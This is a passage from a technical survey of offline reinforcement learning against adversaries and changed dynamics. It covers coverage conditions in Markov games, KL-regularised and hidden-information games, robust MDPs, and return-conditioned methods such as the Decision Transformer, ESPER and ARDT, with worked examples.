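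$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda = I+\sum_{\text{log}}\phi\,\phi^{\top},$$

where β is a constant and the sum runs over the log's entries for that step. If every combination has a feature of its own, this is β/√(n + 1) for a combination seen n times, so the penalty again depends only on the count. Otherwise the learner can generalise. Suppose there are three features, and the log has 100 entries that show only the first and 100 that show only the second. A new combination that is half of each gets a penalty of 0.07β, although it never appears in the log. A combination that shows only the third feature gets the full penalty β.

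Zhong and colleagues call the linear version of unilateral coverage *relative uncertainty*. It is the sum of these square roots over an episode, in the worst case over all one-sided departures from equilibrium. The algorithm's duality gap is at most this number times factors that depend on d and the length of the game, and no algorithm can do better except in those factors. So the log needs to cover only the directions in feature space that one-sided departures can reach, rather than every combination. The players in the log may have changed their strategies over time, as long as rewards and next states followed the true rules of the game.

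Neural networks learn their own features, so this result doesn't cover them. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) allows any function class. For each pair of policies, its algorithm finds all the candidate functions that fit the log and takes the highest and lowest values they give to the starting state. It then subtracts the lowest plausible value of staying from the highest plausible value of switching to another policy. The largest difference bounds what a player could gain by switching, and the algorithm outputs the pair with the smallest bound.

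The proof assumes realisability and completeness for every policy a player might switch to, so it doesn't conflict with the lower bound for Q\*. Its coverage condition is never stricter than unilateral coverage and is sometimes much weaker. If the log covers some deviation poorly, the bound can use a better-covered deviation that is nearly as profitable. In the worst case there is no such deviation, and the condition is the same as unilateral coverage.

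The theorem establishes how much data is enough, but the algorithm isn't practical because it has to search over all policies and functions. The theorem also measures the gap only against adversaries in the policy class that the learner searches. If that class consists of networks of a certain size, the guarantee may not cover an attack by a larger network. Extending the guarantee to all adversaries requires an additional assumption about the policy class.

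### Why a penalty can replace pessimism

In another line of work, both players pay a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero if p and q are the same, and infinite if p uses an action that q never uses. In a one-shot game with reward r, the protagonist maximises and the adversary minimises

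$$J_\eta(\pi,\bar\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large η means a weak penalty. Such games come up in training language models, where the players propose answers to a prompt, the reward records which answer people prefer, and the reference is the model before this training.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses a simple algorithm for this game. It estimates the payoffs from the logged data by least squares, without confidence bounds, and then computes the equilibrium of the penalised game with those estimates.

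Without a penalty, the best reply switches from one action to another as soon as their estimated payoffs cross. With the penalty, the best reply changes gradually, because it plays each action a with probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(η·payoff of a). Suppose a learner misjudges the difference between two actions' payoffs by 0.1. Without a penalty, it may pick the wrong action and lose up to 0.1. With the penalty and η = 1, it loses at most 0.00125 in the penalised objective, and this bound grows with the square of the error.

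In a game, each player's errors also affect the other's reply. The most troublesome errors concern payoffs when both players depart from equilibrium at once, because unilateral coverage doesn't control them. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so these terms cancel when the proof adds up the two players' conditions. The only errors left are those in which one player keeps to equilibrium. The average squared error of least squares shrinks as 1/n, which gives

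$$\text{Gap}\;\lesssim\;(2\eta+10\eta^{3})\,\frac{C}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where C measures unilateral coverage. Earlier bounds for this game used pessimism and shrank as 1/√n. Making the bound ten times smaller now takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. Players don't have to compute the equilibrium exactly either: T rounds of simple updates in self-play add an error of order η/√T.

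However, unilateral coverage requires data on more action combinations in the penalised game, because the equilibrium there gives some probability to every action that the reference uses. In the game with ten actions per player from the previous section, unilateral coverage required 19 of the 100 combinations. With a reference that uses all ten actions, it requires all 100, unless the function class lets the learner infer some payoffs from others. Cui and Du's pessimistic algorithm also computes a valid lower bound on the protagonist's worst-case return even when coverage is poor, whereas this method's least-squares estimate provides no such bound.

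Chen and colleagues state the same 1/n rate for games with many steps, but their theorem has a side condition that almost no game satisfies. It requires

$$\eta\le\frac{1}{4H^{2}\left(1+\eta^{-1}\log(1/\alpha)\right)},$$

where H is the number of steps and α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), and the right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference ever randomises between two actions, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, so the condition fails. If the reference never randomises, the players can only copy it and there is nothing to learn. The fast rate may still hold for longer games, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

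### An adversary that ignores the penalty

A real opponent has no reason to stay near the reference policy. The guarantee for the penalised game still says something about such an opponent, because the KL divergence from the reference is at most log(1/α) for any policy that uses only the reference's actions. The protagonist can lose up to log(1/α)/η because it optimised the penalised objective instead of the return. It can lose the same amount again because the adversary doesn't pay its penalty. If the protagonist is within ε of optimal in the penalised game, its worst-case return is therefore at least

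$$v-\varepsilon-\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{\eta},$$

where v is the best worst-case return without penalties, with both players limited to the reference's actions.

The loss can be large. In the coin game, the protagonist earns 1 if the coins match and can guarantee 0.5 on average by tossing its coin. Suppose the reference policy for both players shows heads 90% of the time. The table gives the exact equilibrium of the penalised game, which a learner would reach with unlimited data.

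| η | Protagonist shows heads | Worst-case return without penalties | 2η + 10η³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.06 | 12 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.37 | 10,020 |
| 100 | 51% | 0.49 | 10,000,200 |

With a strong penalty, the protagonist solves the penalised game perfectly and still loses almost every time to an adversary that always shows tails. Weakening the penalty prevents this, but the factor in the last column, which multiplies the error bound, grows with the cube of η. If C stays fixed, the best compromise is to let η grow as n^(1/4). The bound on the total loss then shrinks as n^(−1/4), more slowly than the 1/√n rate for explicit pessimism. The single-agent results show a similar difference. Liu, Snyder and Wei's bound on the loss in the penalised return requires on the order of 1/ε² entries, while an earlier bound on the loss in the ordinary return required 1/ε⁴. All of these are upper bounds,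 and a sharper analysis might close the gap.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* replaces the unknown equilibrium in the coverage condition with the reference policy, which the learner knows, so coverage is much easier to check. But the error bound includes a factor of exp(ηm) for m players. With two players, this factor is about 7 for η = 1 and almost 500 million for η = 10, so weakening the penalty by raising η loosens the bound even more.

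None of these bounds applies to an adversary that uses an action the reference never uses. If the reference imitates the behaviour adversary, the guarantee doesn't cover any move that the behaviour adversary never made. The KL results are therefore most useful when there is reason to expect the test-time adversary to resemble the reference, and much less useful against an adversary that can do anything.

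### When the players hide information from each other

In the settings covered so far, both players see the whole state, but in an auction or a negotiation each side knows things that the other doesn't. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one-shot games in which each player sees a public context and its own private *type*, such as how much it values an item, and then both act simultaneously. The log has to record both players' types. An auction platform might have such records, but a single bidder usually wouldn't.

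Their coverage condition, *unilateral prescriptive concentrability*, is unilateral coverage for games with hidden information. It requires a finite C\*, with the same formula as before, except that the state now contains the public context and both players' types. Each player's policy may depend only on what that player can see, which is the context and their own type. The formula uses the equilibrium of the game with hidden information.

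An example from the paper shows what difference this makes. Each player has one of K ≥ 3 equally likely types. A player can take a safe action worth 1 point, or name a type, which is worth 2 points if it is the opponent's type and 0 otherwise. The protagonist's reward is half the difference in points. A player that can't see the opponent's type averages 2/K points by guessing, so it takes the safe action. A player that can see the type names it. The log therefore has to cover the safe action well if types are hidden, and correct naming of the opponent's type if they are visible.

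If the players in the log play safe half the time and otherwise name a type at random, C\* is 4K with hidden types and 4K² with visible types, or 40 and 400 for ten types. But C\* can be larger with hidden types if the log rarely shows the safe action. With ten types and the safe action in only one entry out of 101, C\* is 10,201 with hidden types and about 1,020 with visible ones. Hidden information can therefore make a log much better or much worse, depending on how the players in it behaved.

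Liu, Chen and colleagues prove that, if the protagonist's policy is held fixed, an adversary that sees more does not require a log with more coverage, even though it can choose among more policies. C\* depends on the single worst-covered combination, and an adversary that sees only its own type can already play the action in that combination every time it has that type. Hidden information changes the coverage requirement only by changing the equilibrium.

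An adversary who sees more can still do more harm. In the example, two players who can't see each other's types both play safe, and the protagonist's reward is 0. If the adversary learns the protagonist's type, it names that type every time and the reward falls to −½. The guarantee covers only adversaries who don't know the protagonist's type, so it would fail if the type leaked.

The algorithm for small games subtracts count-based penalties from the payoffs, estimates how likely each pair of types is, and finds the protagonist's maximin policy for each public context. Its shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as in games without hidden information, but the constants are large. In the example with ten types and the more favourable log, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence only after almost 900 billion episodes, though a game this simple would probably need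 far fewer. A version for general function classes has the same rate under stronger coverage assumptions. Neither version covers games with several rounds, in which a player's earlier moves can reveal its type or mislead the opponent about it.

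## Proofs about changed dynamics

The guarantees so far assume that rewards and next states follow the same rules in use as they did in the log. Theorists drop that assumption in the *robust Markov decision process*, where the aim is the policy with the best worst case over an uncertainty set U. The set usually contains all dynamics P within some distance, the *radius*, of the *nominal* dynamics that produced the log:

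$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in U}\;J(\pi,P).$$

Li, Wang and Si (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this is again a zero-sum game, in which an adversary chooses the dynamics.

### Solving for the worst case one step at a time

Most proofs assume that the set is *rectangular*: the adversary picks the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action, and its choice in one place does not restrict its choice in another. The learner can then work backwards as usual, taking the worst case at each step:

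$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

*Total variation* (TV), a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an adversary with a TV radius of 0.2 moves probability 0.2 from success to failure, which lowers the action's value from 0.9 to 0.7.

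Rectangularity can make the adversary too powerful. Li, Wang and Si give the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one, although real customers don't know what the shop ordered. Their alternative, the *S-rectangular* set, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but can link its choices across actions. The shop may then do better by randomising its orders, which never helps against the more powerful adversary.

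### A set learned from the log, or a set assumed

An opponent whose actions are recorded can be modeled as an uncertainty set over dynamics, with no radius. In each state, every pair of protagonist and opponent actions gives a distribution over next states, and the set consists of these distributions and their mixtures over the opponent's actions. An opponent that sees the protagonist's action can choose a different mixture for each one, so the set is rectangular. In a simultaneous-move game, the opponent must use the same mixture for all of the protagonist's actions, so the set is S-rectangular. This is why the protagonist can guarantee 0 in the turn-based coin game and ½ in the simultaneous one.

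Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which of three replies the opponent makes. If the log records all three replies often enough, the learner can estimate each probability and find the worst case, 0.4. If the log omits the replies, and the opponent chose among them equally often, the learner sees only a success rate of about 0.63. A total variation set around 0.63 would need a radius of at least 0.23 to include the true worst case, but the learner can't estimate that radius from the log, so someone has to assume a set. The same is true of wind, wear or a new road surface if the log covers only one set of conditions.

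### Two reasons for caution

A learner that faces both scarce data and changed dynamics has to lower its estimates once for each. Suppose the action in the first example succeeded in 90% of logged tries. The table subtracts a standard 95% confidence margin from that rate, and then 0.2 for a possible change in the dynamics.

| Tries in the log | Success rate | Allowing for scarce data | Allowing for changed dynamics as well |
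|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| unlimited | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A learner that makes only the first deduction will eventually guarantee 0.9 when the worst case is 0.7. One that makes only the second will guarantee 0.7 after 100 tries, although the true figure could be as low as 0.58.

In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) turn this into a general method. It first finds all the dynamics consistent with the log. For each policy, it then takes the lowest return over these candidates and the uncertainty set around each, and it outputs the policy whose lowest return is highest.

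A paper that uses an uncertainty set may address only one of the two problems. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026), for example, treats ordinary offline learning as a worst-case problem over a set of dynamics, but the set represents uncertainty due to limited data, not a later change in the environment.

### An algorithm for Kullback–Leibler sets

Shi and Chi measure distance by the KL divergence, so the set for each state and action contains every next-state distribution P with KL(P‖P⁰) ≤ σ, where P⁰ is the nominal distribution and σ is the radius. Their algorithm is called DRVI-LCB.

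1. Split the log in two. Use the counts in one half to decide how many entries to draw from the other half for each state and step. The proof can then treat the drawn entries as independent.
2. Estimate the nominal dynamics P̂ by counting.
3. Working backwards from the last step, find the worst expected value of the next state within the KL set around P̂. This requires a search over only one number, λ:

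$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

4. Add the reward, subtract a penalty and raise any negative result to 0. Choose the action with the highest result.

For a combination that the log shows N times, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{H}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(KHS/\delta)}{\hat P_{\min}N}},$$

where K is the number of recorded episodes and P̂_min is the smallest positive probability among the estimated next states. P̂_min matters because the worst case can depend heavily on rare outcomes. For the action that succeeds 90% of the time, a KL radius of about 0.154 has the same effect as a TV radius of 0.2 and lowers the value to 0.7. Now suppose that one try in a thousand, which would otherwise have succeeded, gives −10. The average barely changes, from 0.9 to 0.889, but the KL worst case drops to about 0.32. A log with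 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of containing no such outcome, and a learner would then still calculate about 0.7.

### Covering states that become common later

The log must also show how to act in situations that were rare under the old dynamics and may be common under the new ones. Shi and Chi's condition, *robust single-policy clipped concentrability*, compares the log with the optimal robust policy under every member of the set:

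$$C^{*}_{\text{rob}}=\max_{h,s,a}\;\max_{P\in U}\;\frac{\min\{d^{*,P}_h(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{\,b}_h(s,a)}.$$

Here d\*,ᴾ is how often the optimal robust policy reaches a combination at step h under the dynamics P, and dᵇ is how often that combination appears in the log. "Clipped" refers to the cap of 1/S, which means that very frequent combinations need not make up an equally large share of the log.

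Suppose a car skids on one recorded trip in a thousand, and the driver in the log always responded correctly. If the dynamics stay the same, the ratio for skidding is 1. With a KL radius of 0.154, the adversary can raise the chance of a skid to about 5%, which makes the ratio about 52 before clipping. With a TV radius of 0.2, it can raise the chance to about 20%, which makes the ratio about 201 before clipping.

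Blanchet and colleagues' condition, *robust partial coverage*, is similar, but it averages the squared ratio over the log instead of taking the largest ratio.

### How much data the KL guarantee takes

Shi and Chi prove that their algorithm comes within ε of the best worst-case return once the number of entries exceeds the order of

$$\frac{S\,C^{*}_{\text{rob}}\,H^{5}}{P^{*}_{\min}\,\sigma^{2}\varepsilon^{2}},$$

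plus a fixed amount that doesn't depend on ε. P\*_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the nominal dynamics when the protagonist follows the optimal robust policy. With ten steps, P\*_min = 0.01 and σ = 0.154, this is about 42,000 times the requirement for the standard problem with the same concentrability, ignoring constants. Part of that difference may come from the proof, since the bound goes to infinity as the radius goes to 0, where the robust problem turns into the standard one.

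They also prove lower bounds for two ranges of the radius σ. For σ up to 1/(20H), every algorithm needs on the order of SC\*H⁴/ε² entries in the hardest cases, as many as in the standard problem. For σ close to log(1/P\*_min), the requirement is SC\*H³/(P\*_min σ²ε²), which matches the number their algorithm needs except for a factor of H².

The second range is quite extreme, because the theorem assumes episodes of about 6,000 steps or more and P\*_min of at most 1/H, which makes the radius at least 2.7. A KL set of that size lets the adversary make any event with a probability above 7% certain. The result confirms that rare transitions make the problem harder, but it gives little information about the factor 1/σ², because σ² is only a logarithmic factor in this range. A radius such as 0.154 lies between the two ranges, where Shi and Chi leave the lower bound open.

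The experiments use a gambler who bets on coin flips and stops when the balance reaches 0 or 50, or after 100 bets. The data come from a coin that shows heads 60% of the time. With 100 samples for every combination of balance, stake and step, DRVI-LCB did better from every starting balance than the same robust method without the penalty.

Shi and Chi then changed the coin's probability of heads. The best policy for the original coin did well when this probability was near 60%, but much worse than the robust policies when it fell below about 50%. A radius of 0.01 allows for a probability as low as about 53%, and a radius of 0.2 allows for about 29%. The experiment shows the benefit of planning for a different probability of heads, but it doesn't test poor coverage, since the data include every possible bet.

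### Events that never appear in the log

Suppose the action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 could also lead to an outcome worth −10 that has never happened.

| | Original action | With a never-recorded outcome worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| TV radius 0.2 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| KL radius 0.154 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The TV adversary can move probability to any outcome. If the best outcome has a probability of at least σ, the worst-case value is

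$$\text{average}-\sigma\,(\text{highest value}-\text{lowest value}),$$

which gives 0.9 − 0.2 × 11 = −1.3. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives the new outcome even the slightest probability, so no finite radius lets it in. In Shi and Chi's formula, an outcome with P̂ = 0 drops out of the sum, however bad it is. The *chi-square* divergence, which adds up squared changes in probability divided by the original probabilities, has the same limitation. A chi-square radius of 0.44 also gives 0.7 and also ignores the new outcome.

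A KL or chi-square set around the logged data therefore can't represent an event that the log doesn't contain. It is suitable when known failures may become more common, such as a slippery patch turning up more often. It offers no protection, at any radius, against the first breakdown of a part that has always worked. A TV set can represent the breakdown, but only if somebody lists it as a possible outcome and gives it a value, because the log contains neither. The set's definition also has to allow outcomes with zero nominal probability. Li, Wang and Si's general definition excludes them, so a TV set under it would also stay at 0.7.

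However, a TV uncertainty set makes coverage much harder. With radius σ, the adversary can send the protagonist to any state with probability at least σ at every step after the first. The log must then contain the right action in every state, so the "partial" coverage in these theorems is partial only over actions. If the old dynamics never reached some state, the robust ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a KL set and finitely many states, the robust ratio is finite whenever the ordinary ratio is.

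The exception is when there is nothing to learn in the worst states. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why earlier work on TV sets assumed *fail-states*, which give no reward and which the protagonist can never leave. A robot broken beyond repair is in such a state. The worst dynamics then move probability only to the fail-states. Missing data about fail-states does no harm, since every action there earns 0.

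Without that assumption, He and colleagues construct cases where one critical state is exponentially rare in training but common at test time. With ten actions, the state can be about a million times as common at test time as in training. Any learner needs an exponential number of episodes to learn what to do there. Their learner can choose its own actions while it gathers data in the training environment. An offline learner has only a log from that environment, which is no better unless the behaviour policy happened to steer toward the critical state.

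### Larger state spaces

Shi and Chi's penalty relies on counts, so it has the same problem with robots as the counting methods for games. Blanchet and colleagues allow general models of the dynamics, including a class of two-layer neural networks. They fit the model to the log by maximum likelihood and keep every model whose predictions are close to the best fit on the recorded states and actions. Under robust partial coverage, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. For a TV set with finitely many states and actions, it is at most on the order of

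$$H^{2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,S^{2}A}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where C is their coverage coefficient.

Known structure can make the S² term in the bound much smaller. Suppose a state consists of 20 yes-or-no features, and each feature's next value depends on only two features and the action. There are about a million states, so S² is about a trillion. The version of the bound for such problems replaces S² with 3,200. The guarantee covers only adversaries that keep this structure, not those that make the features depend on each other in new ways.

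For KL sets, the shortfall bound has an extra factor of exp(H/λ)/ρ, where ρ is the radius and λ comes from a technical assumption. With H = 10 steps and λ = 1, the exponential alone is about 22,000, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by almost 500 million. Blanchet and colleagues say that Shi and Chi's techniques would remove the exponential in small problems, but the bound would then depend on how rare the rarest transition and the rarest recorded combination are. In an infinite state space, these can be arbitrarily rare. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether any method can avoid both the exponential and this dependence.

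The theorem also gives no bound on computing time. The method has to search over policies and, for each policy, over all plausible models and all dynamics near each model. Practical algorithms such as RFQI and RAMBO replace this search with approximations.

### Newer results and what they leave unproved

The choice of distance also affects how much data a learner needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* compares TV and chi-square sets for a learner that can sample any state and action from a simulator any number of times. With a TV set, the robust problem can require less data than the standard one. The adversary can send the protagonist to the worst state with probability σ at every step, so good and bad states differ less in value and the learner has less random variation to average out. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in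 the standard problem, but by less than 5 with a TV radius of 0.2.

A chi-square set never makes the problem easier, because small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the worst case a lot. With the same discount factor and a chi-square radius of 0.2, the lower bound is about 20 times that of the standard problem. These results assume a simulator and may not hold for a log with gaps. In particular, a simulator can produce data about the states that a TV adversary would choose, even if an ordinary policy rarely reaches them.

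Li, Wang and Si also assume a simulator. For S-rectangular sets based on the KL divergence and some related measures, they prove an upper bound that grows in proportion to SA/ε² and stays finite as the radius goes to 0. This suggests that the factor 1/σ² in Shi and Chi's bound is a by-product of their proof, at least for small radii, but the result doesn't establish this for offline data.

Some threats combine a stronger opponent with changed dynamics. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study zero-sum games with a TV set for each player. Their condition requires unilateral coverage under all dynamics in the sets. The upper bound on the number of entries is

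$$\frac{C^{*}S(A+B)H^{4}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,f,$$

where f is supposed to capture the effect of the two radii. But f always lies between H − 1 and H, so the bound grows roughly as H⁵ whatever the radii are. The lower bound grows as H⁴ for radii below about 1/H and as H³/σ for larger ones, where σ is the smaller radius. The two bounds agree on the numbers of states and actions and on ε, but not on the length of the game or the radius.

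There is also a problem with what the theorem guarantees. The published algorithm takes the protagonist's policy from a table that assumes the dynamics most favourable to the protagonist, and the paper's version of the duality gap judges the policy under the same assumption. Suppose the adversary has only one action and the possible rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. A safe action always pays 0.8, and a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0. With a TV radius of 0.2 the values are:

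| | Most favourable dynamics | Least favourable dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Gamble | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The algorithm picks the gamble even with unlimited data, and the paper's gap is 0, although a protagonist maximising its worst-case return should play safe. Using the least favourable dynamics in that table would fix this example, but the published theorem doesn't cover the corrected version. A guarantee for the protagonist against both a recorded opponent and changed dynamics therefore still needs a proof.

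All these theorems take the radius as given. Shi and Chi leave the choice of radius and distance measure to future work. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows that when a learner can combine an old log with new trials, the log's value depends on its coverage relative to the size of the change in the environment. If the log is uninformative, the algorithm learns from the new trials alone. The paper recommends a more varied behaviour policy if the designer expects a larger change. A designer who has only a finished log cannot run new trials or change the policy that produced it.

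## Experiments in small games where the log contains every play

In a large game, a log usually has gaps and records play against a weak adversary. Tang, Marques and colleagues removed the gaps by using games so small that 100,000 random episodes contain every possible line of play. If a trained policy still loses to a strong adversary in such a game, missing data can't be the reason.

The tested methods all learn by imitating recorded behaviour, but they differ in which behaviour they imitate. The algorithms in the proofs instead count replies and subtract penalties.

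### Imitating the episodes that went well

A *return-conditioned policy* is trained by imitation to produce the actions that went with a stated return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021).

1. For every step of every episode in the log, add up the rewards from that step to the end. This sum is the *return-to-go*.
2. Train a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict each recorded action from the latest states, actions and returns-to-go.
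3. At test time, give the network the starting state and a high target return, and take the action that it predicts. Subtract each reward from the target as it arrives, and repeat until the episode ends.

The method never compares the values of actions or works backwards from the end of the game. It still averaged 74.7 on nine logs from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning. An expert scores 100 on this scale.

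Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to work out what such a policy does with unlimited data. If β is the behaviour policy and g is the target return, the trained policy plays

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}.$$

The policy therefore favours actions that were common in the log and actions that often led to exactly the target return, regardless of what other returns they led to. This is harmless if every action has a fixed outcome, because an action that produced the target return once will do so again. If outcomes are random, the action may have produced that return by luck.

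Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and H steps, the policy falls short of its target by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^{2}.$$

Here ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α_f is the share of logged episodes that reached the target. The bound is zero if nothing is random. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the D4RL tasks are nearly deterministic, so good scores on them are weak evidence of performance in games. An opponent that varies its play makes outcomes unpredictable for the learner even if the rules involve no chance.

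A log that contains every action in every state isn't enough for this method either, because the method needs whole episodes that reached the target return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a problem without any randomness in which learning a good policy this way requires on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, where H is the number of steps, or ten billion episodes for 20 steps. Methods that work backwards can avoid needing so many by combining the good parts of different episodes. In games of one or two moves, 100,000 episodes are enough for both kinds of method.

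### Gambling against an adversary that picks the outcome

Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game called Gambling, in which the protagonist chooses one of three arms and the episode ends. In their version, a coin toss decides the outcome of the first two arms. Tang and colleagues replace the coin toss with an adversary, who sees which arm the protagonist chose before deciding the outcome.

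| Arm | Possible returns | Average if both are equally likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 or −15 | −5 | −15 |
| Second | 1 or −6 | −2.5 | −6 |
| Third | always 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third arm has the best average and the best worst case, so anyone who sees this table would choose it. The protagonist and adversary that produced the log both chose at random, so each arm appears in a third of the episodes.

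Suppose the Decision Transformer gets a target return of 5. Only the first arm ever returned 5, so Bayes' rule gives that arm a probability of 1. The adversary then always picks −15.

With a target of 1, two arms qualify. The second arm returned 1 in half of its episodes, which is 1/6 of the log, and the third arm did so in all of its episodes, which is 1/3 of the log. The policy therefore plays the second arm with probability

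$$\frac{1/6}{1/6+1/3}=\frac13$$

and the third arm with probability 2/3.

| Policy | Return against the recorded adversary | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Target 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Target 1 | −0.17 | −1.33 |
| Plain imitation of the log | −2.17 | −6.67 |
| Always the third arm | 1 | 1 |

A policy conditioned on the highest return in the log does worse than one that copies the log without a target. A policy conditioned on a return of 1, the best that anyone can guarantee, is still vulnerable to the adversary a third of the time. The return alone doesn't distinguish episodes in which the adversary could have prevented a return of 1 from those in which it could not.

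This matches what Paster and colleagues measured in the coin-toss version. Their best return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs, and the exact calculation gives −0.17. Tang and colleagues write that the Decision Transformer tends to play the second and third arms equally often when the target is 1. With random data, the ratio should instead be one to two, although a trained network may deviate from the exact probabilities. Tang and colleagues also found that performance fell further as the target rose from 1 toward 5, because the network chose the first arm more often.

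A longer log doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. In a version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where chance decides which tiles appear, the return-conditioned policy didn't improve when Paster and colleagues increased the log from 250,000 to five million steps.

The behaviour policy can also bias the result. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the behaviour policy chooses the better action only 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half the successes, so a policy conditioned on success plays both equally often.

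### Conditioning on the average return

ESPER, a three-phase method from Paster and colleagues, replaces each observed return with an average over similar episodes, so that one lucky result no longer makes an action look good.

1. Sort the episodes into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and a second network uses them to predict the next state. Training rewards the first network for clusters that reveal which actions the agent took, and penalises it for clusters that help the second network. The clusters should then reflect the agent's choices and not its luck.
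2. Compute the average return of each cluster.
3. Train a Decision Transformer with these averages in place of the observed returns.

In Gambling, the natural clusters are the three arms, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1, so a policy given a target return of 1 imitates only the episodes that used the third arm. ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 in the coin-toss version, as did Conservative Q-Learning.

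ESPER also does well when an adversary picks the outcome, but only because the arm with the best average happens to have the best worst case. The average depends on how the recorded adversary played. If that adversary had given −15 in fewer than 20% of the episodes with the first arm, the arm would have averaged more than 1, and ESPER would have chosen it and lost 15 to a better adversary.

In the two-action game from the introduction, the first action has the higher average return, but the second has the higher worst-case return (1 instead of 0). Tang and colleagues trained three policies on a log of this game and gave each a target return of 6, the highest in the game.

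| Policy conditioned on | Probability of the second action | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Observed return (Decision Transformer) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Average return | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated worst-case return (ARDT, described below) | 0.9994 | 0.9994 |

Both actions can lead to a return of 6 if the adversary replies badly, so the Decision Transformer chooses between them almost at random. Averaging makes the result worse here because it replaces the near-random choice with a strong preference for the wrong action.

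### The adversary for which the guarantee holds

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes an adversary against which such a policy is sure to reach its target. Let each episode have a label z, such as its observed return. The policy copies what the protagonist did in episodes with that label. Assume that chance events in the dynamics are no different in those episodes than in others, which is always true if the dynamics are deterministic. The policy then reaches label z with certainty if the test-time adversary plays

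$$\bar\pi_{\text{test}}(\bar a\mid \text{history},s,a)=P_{\text{log}}(\bar a\mid \text{history},s,a,\text{label}=z).$$

The right-hand side is how the recorded adversary behaved in the episodes with label z. In the proof, the protagonist and the adversary each copy their own actions from those episodes, so together they reproduce the same episodes, all of which have label z.

For a Decision Transformer with a target of 5 in Gambling, the adversary in the theorem's formula always pays out 5 on the first arm, whereas the adversary in the log did so only half the time. Tang and colleagues write that the theorem guarantees good performance from the Decision Transformer and ESPER only against the behaviour adversary, which is the one in the log. This is too generous to the Decision Transformer, which with a target of 5 loses 5 on average even to that adversary. The summary fits ESPER better, because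 ESPER's clusters are supposed to carry no information about the adversary's replies, and the adversary in the formula is then the one in the log.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so it doesn't prove that the policy fails against adversaries that don't meet it. For problems without an adversary, Paster and colleagues had earlier proved that a policy reliably reaches a label if and only if knowing the label doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. Experiments in the game Gambling show that the policy's failures do occur in games.

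### How ARDT estimates the worst case

Tang and colleagues' *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (ARDT) labels each action with an estimate of its worst-case return, which requires a log that records the adversary's actions. The target for the estimate combines the *in-sample minimum*, which is the lowest value over the adversary actions in the log, with the highest value over the protagonist's recorded actions at the next step.

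To estimate minimums and maximums without listing every action, ARDT uses *expectile regression*. Ordinary regression minimises the squared error and so predicts the average. Expectile regression minimises

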